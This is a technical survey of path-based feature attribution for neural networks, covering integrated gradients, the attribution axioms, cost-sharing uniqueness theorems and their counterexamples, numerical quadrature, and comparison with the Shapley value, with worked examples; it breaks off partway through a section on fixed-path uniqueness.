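# Path-based feature attribution for neural networks: uniqueness and dependence on the baseline

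## Path attributions, baselines and the axioms

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine learning model by dividing it among the features of the input. An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature's contribution to the output. In an image classifier, the features are pixel values and the output might be the score for "goldfinch". In a model that estimates insurance premiums, the features might be entries in a person's credit record. The number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

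Path attribution methods compute each feature's attribution by adding up the model's gradient along a path from a reference input, the baseline, to the input of interest. The best known is integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They tried it on networks for object recognition, grading diabetic eye disease, question classification, translation and chemistry. IG helped them debug a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours, which led them to discover that the architecture did not fully combine its information about atoms with its information about pairs of atoms.

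### Saturation

In a linear model, we can attribute the output to each feature by multiplying the feature's value by its coefficient. The closest equivalent to a coefficient in a deep network is the partial derivative of the output with respect to the feature, so one might multiply the gradient at the input by the feature values. This works badly once the output has saturated, meaning it has levelled off and no longer responds to small changes in the input.

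Sundararajan and colleagues give a network with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the feature gets zero attribution if we use the gradient, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. Smooth functions can have the same problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, whose derivative at $x = 1$ is only about 0.034, although the output rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

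Large networks behave this way too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) ran Inception V4, an image classifier, on a series of images interpolated between a baseline and a photograph. The output for the correct class rose early in the series, then barely changed as the images approached the full photograph. This is roughly what one would expect, since small changes to the pixels of a clear picture seldom make its subject harder to recognize.

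The remedy is to integrate the gradient along a path to the input instead of evaluating it only at the input. In the exponential example, integrating the derivative $5e^{-5x}$ from 0 to 1 recovers the full 0.993. But this requires choosing a starting point and, when there are several features, a path.

### Models, baselines and paths

A *model* $F$ is one real-valued output of a network, treated as a function of the input features $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$. A classifier with a thousand classes therefore gives a thousand models, and the network's weights are not part of $F$. The *baseline* $x'$ is the input that the method compares with $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate it by arguing that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. They used a black image as the baseline for vision models and an all-zero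 embedding vector for text, but what makes a good baseline is a separate question.

A *path* is a continuous, piecewise smooth curve $\gamma(t)$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. It is *monotone* if no feature reverses direction along it. The 2017 paper defines paths as smooth and does not formally require them to be monotone. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that one path drawn in the 2017 paper has a corner, so "smooth" has to mean piecewise smooth, and that the definition seems meant to cover only monotone paths.

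Each path gives a *path method*, which assigns to feature $i$ the number

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \gamma_i'(t) \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big) \, dt .$$

At each moment the integrand is the steepness of $F$ in the direction of feature $i$, multiplied by the speed at which that feature is moving. IG is the path method for the straight line $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$. On that line, whose points can also be written $(1-t)x' + tx$, feature $i$ moves at the constant speed $x_i - x_i'$, which comes out of the integral:

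$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \left[ \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big((1-t)\,x' + t\,x\big) \, dt \right] (x_i - x_i') .$$

So IG is the feature's change from baseline to input times its average partial derivative along the straight line between them. Economists know this formula as the Aumann–Shapley method, published in 1974, which splits the cost of a joint project among the participants whose demands caused it.

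The exact integral depends on the curve but not on the speed of travel along it, as *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes for its own application in genetics. Moving faster along a stretch of the curve scales $\gamma_i'(t)$ up and the time spent there down by the same factor, so the two changes cancel.

What ties the attributions to the output is *completeness*: they sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. The proof takes one line. By the chain rule, the rate at which $F$ changes along the path is the sum over features of steepness times speed, and so

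$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t)) \, \gamma_i'(t) \, dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt} F(\gamma(t)) \, dt = F(x) - F(x') .$$

The last step is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the whole derivation is the fundamental theorem for line integrals. Integrating a function's gradient along any curve gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends. This fixes the sum of the attributions, but the individual attributions can and do depend on the path.

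Completeness means that a path attribution divides up the difference between the model's outputs at the baseline and the input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) counts it as a failure of IG that a feature can get zero when the entire path lies in a flat region, even if a somewhat larger move would change the output. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ is 0 everywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so both features get zero. These attributions correctly divide an output difference of zero, but they give no information about how the model would respond to larger inputs.

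ReLU networks have kinks, where partial derivatives do not exist. This is usually harmless. If the path crosses the kinks only at isolated points, the proof works on each stretch between crossings, and the results add up. The proof can fail when the path runs along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The kink is the diagonal, which has zero area, but the straight-line path lies entirely on it, so IG is undefined for this input and baseline.

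### One model, three paths

Take $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output goes from 0 to 1, so there is one unit to divide between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The partial derivatives are $\partial F/\partial x_1 = 2x_1x_2$ and $\partial F/\partial x_2 = x_1^2$.

Both features equal $t$ on the straight line. Feature 1 gets $\int_0^1 2t^2 \, dt = 2/3$ and feature 2 gets $\int_0^1 t^2 \, dt = 1/3$.

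Another path changes feature 1 first, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and then feature 2, from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. While feature 1 changes, $x_2$ is 0 and the output stays constant, so feature 1's attribution is 0. While feature 2 changes, $x_1$ is 1 and the partial derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 1 throughout, so feature 2's attribution is 1. If feature 2 changes first instead, it does so while $x_1$ is 0, so its attribution is 0 and feature 1's is $\int_0^1 2x_1 \, dx_1 = 1$.

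| Path from (0,0) to (1,1) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Feature 1 first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows are all correct, and they differ because the model contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. The feature that moves last gets the whole unit because the other is already in place. The straight line moves both features together and splits the unit, with the larger share going to feature 1 because it enters squared. The gradient at the input is $(2, 1)$, which happens to be proportional to IG in this example but sums to 3.

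### The axioms

Attributions depend on the path, so the choice of path needs a justification. One could test attributions empirically, for example by altering the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output drops. But Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or effects of the altered images being unnatural. They instead used axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Six axioms recur in the literature.

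- *Completeness.* The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Every row of the table above sums to 1.
- *Linearity.* The attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. The model $G = x_2$ gets $(0, 1)$ on the inputs above, so under IG $F + 3G$ must get $(2/3, 1/3) + (0, 3) = (2/3, 10/3)$.
- *Dummy*, which the 2017 paper calls sensitivity(b). A feature on which the model never depends gets zero, as feature 1 does in $G = x_2$.
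- *Sensitivity(a).* If input and baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The gradient breaks this axiom on $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$.
- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Whether the code multiplies $x_1^2$ by $x_2$ or $x_1$ by $x_1x_2$ must make no difference.
- *Symmetry-preserving.* If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal input values and equal baseline values, they get equal attributions. In $x_1x_2$, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, each must get 1/2.

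Implementation invariance looks too obvious to need saying, yet some well-known methods violate it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass contributions backwards through the network one layer at a time, using finite differences where ordinary backpropagation uses derivatives, and the chain rule does not hold for finite differences in general. Sundararajan and colleagues exhibit two small networks,

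$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

which agree on every input. Both of the older methods explain them differently at $(3,1)$. IG from $(0,0)$ gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for either one, because only the function's derivatives enter the formula.

Every path method satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the function's gradients, which don't depend on how the network implements the function. Linearity holds because differentiation and integration are both linear, and dummy holds because the integrand is zero for any feature the function doesn't depend on.

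The 2017 paper derives Sensitivity(a) from completeness, arguing that if only one feature differs between the baseline and the input, the whole difference in output must go to that feature. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that this is true for monotone paths, where the other features stay fixed, but not in general. In the running example, the baseline $(0,1)$ differs from the input $(1,1)$ only in feature 1. Along the path $(0,1) \to (0,0) \to (1,0) \to (1,1)$, the output stays at 0 on the first two legs and rises to 1 on the last, where only feature 2 changes. The attribution is therefore $(0,1)$, which satisfies completeness but gives the whole difference to feature 2, even though that feature has the same value in the baseline and the input.

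Symmetry-preserving is the axiom that monotone path methods can fail. On $x_1x_2$, moving feature 1 first gives attributions of $(0,1)$, but the axiom requires $(1/2, 1/2)$, which the straight line gives. The axiom does not apply to $x_1^2x_2$, whose features are not interchangeable, so it does not by itself rule out any row of the table.

### Computing the integral

For most networks the integral has no closed form, and software replaces it with a sum. The original recipe evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and averages:

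$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

Completeness provides a practical check on the approximation. The exact attributions must sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, which takes only two runs of the model to compute. If the sum of the approximate attributions is far from this difference, $m$ is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for their translation network, which is highly nonlinear.

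On the running example the sum comes to $1 + 3/(2m) + 1/(2m^2)$, where it should be 1. A single step gives $(2, 1)$, which is again the gradient at the input. Ten steps give $(0.770, 0.385)$, whose sum is 15.5% too high, and it takes 31 steps to get within 5%. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* states a general bound on this rule's error in the total, $L\|x - x'\|^2/(2m)$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change along the line. Doubling the steps halves the bound. Nobody knows $L$ for a real network, so the bound explains how the error shrinks as $m$ grows but can't be used to choose $m$.

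The error depends on where the points are placed as well as how many there are. With ten points at the midpoints of the intervals instead of the right-hand ends, the total for the running example is 0.9975. Gauss–Legendre quadrature does better by choosing both the points and their weights so that $m$ points integrate every polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. The integrands in the running example have degree 2, so two points, at about $t = 0.211$ and $t = 0.789$, give exactly $(2/3, 1/3)$. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph network entirely from polynomial operations so that the quadrature is exact; with four polynomial blocks, eight points are enough. Ordinary networks are not polynomials, so exactness is not guaranteed for them. The *Integrated Gradients* page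 in the documentation of Captum, a PyTorch library, lists Gauss–Legendre with 50 steps and a baseline of zero as the defaults. Captum can also return the completeness gap, which it calls the "convergence delta".

How many steps are enough varies a good deal:

- Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the gap on the image classifier InceptionV3 over roughly 40,000 images. With evenly spaced points it averaged 71% of the output difference at 16 steps, 17% at 64 and 6.6% at 128, still outside the 5% mark. Concentrating the points where the gradient changes fastest cut the 16-step figure to 40% but made almost no difference at 128.
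- *XU-RS* (2026), which applies IG to a language model, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.
- *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which scores routes through a network instead of input features, had a gap below 1% even at its smallest step counts.

A small gap is necessary for accurate attributions but not sufficient. Feng and colleagues prove that the gap equals the numerical error in the *summed* integral, and errors in individual features can cancel in the sum. For $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the exact attribution is $(1, -1)$. One step of the original recipe gives $(2, -2)$, which is wrong by a factor of two for both features but still has the correct sum of 0. Swain and Singhi therefore treat the gap as a lower bound on the true error. A safer test is to compare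 each attribution with its value on a much finer grid. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* did this with a 512-step reference and found that at 64 steps the top-ranked routes overlapped with the reference by more than 0.9 for the vast majority of images. Neither test helps in choosing a path, because every path satisfies completeness exactly.

### Two questions about uniqueness

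People who call IG "unique" may have either of two things in mind, and the answers have little to do with each other.

One question is whether only one attribution method satisfies a given list of axioms when the model can be anything. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods satisfying four of the axioms above and that IG is the only symmetry-preserving path method, but later authors have disputed both claims with counterexamples.

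The other question is whether the attributions from a fixed rule, say IG, determine the function $F$ that the network computes. The network's weights cannot be recovered, because implementation invariance makes attributions identical for all networks that compute the same function. A single attribution does not determine the function either. For example, the linear model $G = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2$ and the function $x_1^2x_2$ both get $(2/3, 1/3)$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the same baseline, their attributions differ at the input $(1,0)$, where $G$ gets $(2/3, 0)$ and $x_1^2x_2$ gets $(0,0)$. The question is then which collections of attributions, over which inputs and baselines, determine $F$ uniquely.

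## Whether the axioms leave only path methods

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They cited a cost-sharing theorem from economics rather than proving the claim themselves. The theorem is correct, but it rests on assumptions that neural networks do not meet.

### Cost sharing and Friedman's theorem

In a cost-sharing problem, several agents each demand some quantity of a good, and a rule divides the joint cost among them. Let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s demand and $C(x)$ the cost of meeting all the demands. This is an attribution problem with a baseline of zero, where the demands are the features, $C$ is the model and the cost shares are the attributions.

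The Aumann–Shapley rule is IG in this setting. It charges agent $i$

$$x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}(tx)\, dt ,$$

which is the agent's demand times a price per unit. The price is the average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their full size. Suppose two towns draw 1 and 3 units of water from a plant whose cost is the square of total demand, 16 in this case. When demand has reached a fraction $t$ of its full size, one more unit costs $2 \cdot 4t = 8t$, whichever town it is for. The average is 4, so the towns pay 4 and 12. Aumann and Shapley devised the formula for games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. Billera, Heath and Raanan later turned it into a pricing rule, as McLean, Pazgal and Sharkey (2004), in *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices*, recount.

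Other paths give other rules. One could serve the first town completely and charge it the cost of doing so, then charge the second town whatever its water adds to the bill. One could also average the charges from several paths. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that under certain axioms nothing else is possible. His theorem concerns cost functions that have continuous first derivatives, are zero at zero demand and never fall when a demand rises, and it considers only rules whose cost shares are never negative. Such a rule satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it is an *ensemble of monotone path methods*, a weighted average

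$$A_i(F) = \int A_i^{\gamma}(F)\, d\mu(\gamma)$$

of path methods over monotone paths $\gamma$. The weights $\mu$ are non-negative and sum to 1. They may depend on the baseline and the input but not on $F$. The average may run over infinitely many paths, as Friedman noted in a working paper on the same result. He also needed only additivity, a weaker form of linearity in which the shares for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the shares.

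The smallest case, in which two agents each demand one indivisible unit, shows what each assumption contributes. Serving agent 1 alone costs $C_1$, serving agent 2 alone costs $C_2$, and serving both costs $C_{12}$. A linear rule charges agent 1 $aC_1 + bC_2 + dC_{12}$, where $a$, $b$ and $d$ are fixed coefficients.

- If agent 1 adds nothing to the cost, then $C_1 = 0$ and $C_{12} = C_2$. Dummy requires a charge of zero, so $b = -d$.
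- If agent 2 adds nothing, then $C_2 = 0$ and $C_{12} = C_1$. Dummy and completeness require agent 1 to pay the whole bill, so $a + d = 1$.

The two charges are therefore

$$aC_1 + (1-a)(C_{12} - C_2) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-a)C_2 + a(C_{12} - C_1).$$

This is the rule "serve agent 1 first" with weight $a$, plus the rule "serve agent 2 first" with weight $1-a$. So far $a$ could be any number, including 2 or $-1$. Now suppose that serving either agent alone is free and serving both costs 1. Agent 1 then pays $1-a$ and agent 2 pays $a$. If neither charge may be negative, $a$ must lie between 0 and 1, so the combined rule is a weighted average of the two.

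Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, prove the general version for whole-number demands, again assuming that costs never fall and shares are never negative. They represent a rule as one unit of flow through a grid from zero demand to full demand, where each edge adds one unit to one agent's demand. The flow splits into paths, and the amount on each path is its weight. Their result does not require dummy, and without that axiom the rule may charge the cost increase along an edge to anyone. For example, it could split every bill in fixed proportions, or charge rural and urban letters the same postage although rural delivery costs more. Dummy requires the rule to charge each edge's cost increase to the agent whose demand rises along that edge.

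### The claim for networks

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) justified applying cost-sharing results to neural networks by remarking that, mathematically, cost sharing is attribution with the baseline fixed at zero. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) were more careful. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, they only "suspect" that a result like Friedman's holds for attribution. They also point out that a function may fall as well as rise, so negative attributions can make sense. Their uniqueness theorem includes a non-negativity axiom, which is missing from the list in the 2017 paper.

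Before testing the 2017 claim, Lundstrom and colleagues had to define "path methods". The term must include ensembles, because an average of methods that satisfy the four axioms also satisfies them. They took the paths to be monotone, as in Friedman's theorem. They then compared Friedman's setting with that of neural networks, where the output can fall when a feature rises, derivatives can jump, the baseline need not be zero, and attributions can be negative. The last difference makes the claim false, because the requirement that shares be non-negative had excluded weights such as 2 and $-1$.

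A variation on their counterexample uses $F = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The path goes once around the unit square, through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The partial derivatives are $\partial F/\partial x_1 = x_2$ and $\partial F/\partial x_2 = x_1$, so a leg contributes only if the feature that doesn't change along it equals 1.

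| Leg | What changes | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | Feature 1 rises, feature 2 is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | Feature 2 rises, feature 1 is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) to (0,1) | Feature 1 falls, feature 2 is 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) to (0,0) | Feature 2 falls, feature 1 is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) to (1,0) | Feature 1 rises, feature 2 is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | Feature 2 rises, feature 1 is 1 | 0 | 1 |
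| Total | | −1 | 2 |

For other baselines and inputs, we stretch the loop to fit the box with the two points as opposite corners. This defines a path method for every input, and like all path methods it satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. But no ensemble of monotone path methods can produce $(-1, 2)$, so the claim is false. Both partial derivatives are nonnegative on the square, and neither feature decreases along a monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so both attributions are nonnegative on every such path and in every average of them.

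The formula for two agents gives the same result, $(-1, 2)$, when $a = 2$. Adding the loop is equivalent to doubling the attributions from the path that moves feature 1 first and subtracting those from the path that moves feature 2 first. The running example $x_1^2x_2$ also gets $(-1, 2)$, because it has the same values as $x_1x_2$ at the corners of the square.

A path can make any number of loops. With $k$ loops in this direction the attributions are $(-k, 1+k)$, and with $k$ loops in the other direction they are $(k, 1-k)$. Weighted averages of these give every pair in between, so for this model and input, the four axioms in the 2017 claim allow any two attributions that sum to 1.

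Lundstrom and colleagues use a similar stretched loop as a counterexample to a 2020 claim by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, who had added affine scale invariance to the axioms. A change of units does not affect a loop that stretches with the box, so the added axiom does not exclude the loop.

### The repair

The missing axiom is *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no attribution be negative if $F$ never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. The looped path violates this axiom on $x_1x_2$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for models with continuous first derivatives, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods.

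It is easy to show that every monotone path method, and every average of such methods, satisfies the four axioms. The converse, that only these methods satisfy them, is proved by turning the model into a cost function so that Friedman's theorem applies.

1. *Only the box between baseline and input matters.* Suppose two models $G$ and $H$ agree everywhere in the box. Then $G - H$ is zero there, so it never falls, and neither does $H - G$. Both differences get non-negative attributions. By linearity the attributions of one are minus those of the other, so all of them are zero, and $G$ and $H$ get the same attributions.
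2. *Move the baseline to zero.* Shift the coordinates, and reflect any feature that is lower in the input than in the baseline, so that every feature now rises from zero. Subtract the constant $F(x')$ from the model. By dummy, a constant gets zero attribution, so this changes nothing.
3. *Add a linear term.* The partial derivatives are continuous on a closed box, so they are bounded. Choose numbers $c_i$ large enough that every $\partial F/\partial x_i + c_i$ is at least zero. Then $F + \sum_i c_ix_i$ never falls and is a legitimate cost function. Non-decreasing positivity guarantees non-negative shares, and Friedman's theorem expresses the attributions as an ensemble.
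4. *Subtract the linear term.* The term $c_ix_i$ depends only on feature $i$, so by dummy and completeness its whole contribution goes to that feature. It makes the same contribution on every monotone path. What remains is the same ensemble, now applied to $F$.

For example, $F = x_1x_2 - x_2$ falls when $x_2$ rises, unless $x_1$ is 1. Adding $x_2$ gives $x_1x_2$, which never falls and has attributions $(1/2, 1/2)$ on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Subtracting the added term's attributions, $(0, 1)$, leaves $(1/2, -1/2)$, which IG also gives for $F$ directly. The new axiom therefore still allows negative attributions, provided the model falls somewhere.

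ReLU networks lack continuous derivatives, so the result for smooth models does not cover them directly. Lundstrom and colleagues extend it to networks built from max functions and layers given by convergent power series, which include ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh and most other common layers. They show that the kinks of such a network occupy zero volume. Suppose a method satisfies the four axioms on this larger class and gives an attribution for a particular network and input. If almost all the paths in the ensemble that represents the method on smooth models, by weight, spend zero time on the kinks, the same ensemble gives this attribution. The proof approximates the partial derivative by smooth functions from below and from above. Non-decreasing positivity then bounds the attribution on both sides, and the two bounds meet in the limit.

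Whether a method meets the condition on the paths depends on the model and the input. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, IG fails the condition because its path runs along the kink at $x_1 = x_2$. The two paths that move one feature at a time meet it because they touch the kink only at their ends. Moving feature 1 first gives the attributions $(1, 0)$, moving feature 2 first gives $(0, 1)$, and any average of the two is well defined.

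### Without the extra axiom

Lundstrom and colleagues also conjecture that the methods satisfying the original four axioms (completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance) are exactly the ensembles of path methods whose paths may reverse direction but have bounded length. Some bound is necessary. For $x_1x_2$, a path that goes clockwise around the unit square $n$ times and then straight to $(1,1)$ gives attributions $(0.5 + n, 0.5 - n)$. If an ensemble puts weight $1/2^k$ on the path with $2^k$ loops, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, the loops add 1 to feature 1's attribution for every $k$. That attribution is therefore infinite, and completeness fails.

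They left the conjecture open. For models with continuous second derivatives, a counterexample is not hard to find. Choose any point $p$ in the box and define, for a model with two features,

$$A_1 = \mathrm{IG}_1 + \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}(p), \qquad A_2 = \mathrm{IG}_2 - \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}(p).$$

The extra terms cancel in the sum, so completeness holds. They are linear in $F$, they do not depend on how the network computes $F$, and they vanish if $F$ ignores either feature. All four axioms hold, yet this is not an ensemble of paths of bounded length. If no path is longer than $M$, an ensemble can give a feature at most $M$ times the largest absolute value of its partial derivative. But the function

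$$\tfrac{1}{k}\sin\big(k(x_1-p_1)\big)\sin\big(k(x_2-p_2)\big)$$

has partial derivatives between $-1$ and 1, while its mixed derivative at $p$ is $k$, which can be as large as we like. The construction does not settle the conjecture for classes that include ReLU networks, because their second derivatives do not exist at the kinks. It does show that for smooth networks the four axioms allow methods that are not path methods in any useful sense.

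Non-decreasing positivity also excludes this method. Subtracting the function above from $x_1 + x_2$ gives a non-decreasing function, but for large $k$ the method assigns feature 1 a negative attribution.

### Is non-decreasing positivity reasonable for a network?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the axiom by arguing that if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output, then no feature can have contributed to a decrease. The axiom alone applies only to models that are monotone in all their features, which may exclude nearly all networks, but together with the other three it applies much more widely. Lundstrom and colleagues show that if $F$ never falls as feature $i$ alone moves towards its input value, then feature $i$'s attribution cannot be negative, however the other features affect the output. The proof again adds linear terms, this time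 in the other features, to make the whole model non-decreasing.

This version applies to realistic models. Suppose a lender builds a credit model so that a higher income never lowers the score, and an applicant's income is above the baseline. A negative attribution to income would mean that this income lowered their score relative to the baseline, which is false whatever the values of the other features. The looped path can produce such an attribution, and a method that does so seems unsuitable for explaining an output by its input features.

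The axiom is less convincing when the path has a meaning. *Conductance*, for example, attributes the output to the neurons of a hidden layer. As the input moves along the straight line, the hidden neurons' activations also trace a path, and Lundstrom and colleagues observe that this path may not be monotone. Suppose that while the input moves from the baseline ($t = 0$) to its final value ($t = 1$), one neuron's activation is $t$ and another's is $4t(1-t)$, and that the rest of the network multiplies the two. The second activation rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0. Integrating along this path gives $2/3$ to the first neuron and $-2/3$ to the second, although the product never falls when either activation rises. The negative number correctly describes what happened along the path, because the second activation rose while the first was small and fell while the first was large, but it does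 not describe a comparison of the endpoints, where the second activation is 0 both times. Paths from generative models, which are designed to stay close to realistic images, can also reverse the direction in which individual pixels change.

So the axiom seems right for explaining how the input differs from the baseline, but too strict for explaining how the output changed during a particular transition. Linearity is also open to some doubt. Both proofs depend on comparing $F$ with $F$ plus a large linear term, and someone who does not care how a method treats such artificial models has less reason to accept the conclusion.

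### The Shapley value

Even with non-decreasing positivity, many methods remain. The best known apart from IG is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the winnings of a team. The popular SHAP method brought it to machine learning. For a model with a baseline, start with every feature at its baseline value and switch the features to their input values one at a time, in some order. Credit each feature with the change in output when it switches. The Shapley value is the average credit over all $n!$ orders,

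$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ F\big(x_{P \cup \{i\}}\big) - F\big(x_{P}\big) \Big],$$

where $P$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $x_P$ has the features in $P$ at their input values and the rest at their baseline values.

Each order corresponds to a monotone path along the edges of the box, and the path integral along each edge equals the change in output. The Shapley value is therefore an ensemble of $n!$ monotone path methods with equal weights. It satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, implementation invariance, non-decreasing positivity and symmetry preservation. None of the axioms so far distinguishes it from IG, although requiring a single path would. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this in their 2017 paper.

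In the running example, moving feature 1 first gave $(0, 1)$ and moving feature 2 first gave $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value is the average of these, $(1/2, 1/2)$, whereas IG gives $(2/3, 1/3)$. Weighting the two orders unequally can produce any other pair of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. For this model and input, the repaired theorem therefore shows only that both attributions are at least zero.

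IG and the Shapley value can differ much more than this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider $x_1^{100}x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,2)$, where the output is $2^{101}$. IG gives $100/101$ of the output to feature 1, while the Shapley value gives half to each feature. The two authors find the equal split naive and IG's split more equitable.

That judgement depends on how the features are recorded. For example, $x_1^2x_2$ is the volume of a box with height $x_2$ and a square base of side $x_1$. If the data list the area of the base instead of its side, the model becomes a plain product and IG gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ for the same box. The Shapley value does not change, because it depends only on the model's outputs at the corners, where each feature has either its baseline or its input value. It is therefore robust to recoding, but it does not reflect the model's behaviour between the corners.

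IG and the Shapley value can disagree about which features matter. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, feature 1 is the smaller all along the straight line from baseline to input, so IG gives $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value is $(1/2, 1/2)$, because the output rises only when the second feature to switch from its baseline value to its input value does so, and each feature is second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

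Sun and Sundararajan showed that the methods agree for all baselines and inputs exactly when $F$ is a multilinear function plus functions of single features. In a multilinear function, no feature is raised to a power above 1. For example, the methods always agree on $x_1x_2 + x_1^3$ but not on $x_1^2x_2$.

The same paper describes a connection between the Shapley value and IG. Averaging over random monotone walks along the edges of a grid that divides the box gives the Shapley value when each feature takes one step. As the grid becomes finer, most walks stay close to the diagonal, and for sufficiently regular models the average approaches IG. If each feature takes $m$ equal steps in the running example and all walks are equally likely, feature 2 gets $1/3 + 1/(6m)$. This is $1/2$ for one step, $5/12$ for two and 0.35 for ten. IG is thus the Shapley value of a game in which every small increment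 of a feature is a separate player, which is close to how Aumann and Shapley arrived at it.

Following a single order through an image of 100 by 100 pixels takes about 10,000 runs of the network if each pixel is one feature. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that IG needs far fewer. They also worry that the intermediate inputs along such an order, in which some pixels come from the photograph and the rest from the baseline, look unlike anything in the training data. If the baseline is black, IG's intermediate images are dimmed copies of the photograph, which are also unusual but keep the shapes intact.

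### Once the path is fixed

Friedman's theorem and its corrected version start from a method and show that it must be an average over paths. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, instead start from a path and prove that, under stated assumptions, the integral is the only reasonable way to divide the change in output along it. They use this result to justify focusing on the choice of path, which they make with a generative model.

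Their theorem considers a smooth path that never stops moving and models with continuous first derivatives near it. Call the integrand of the path formula,

$$h_i(t) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\, \gamma_i'(t),$$

the *trace* of feature $i$. The rule must satisfy completeness and linearity, and it must not depend on the speed of travel. A feature whose trace is zero throughout must get zero, which is a stronger form of dummy because the model may depend on that feature away from the path. The main assumption is that feature $i$'s attribution depends on the model only through $h_i$, and continuously so. Finally, the traces must be *separable*. For any trace that feature $i$ has in some model, there must be another model in which feature $i$ has the same trace and all other traces are zero.

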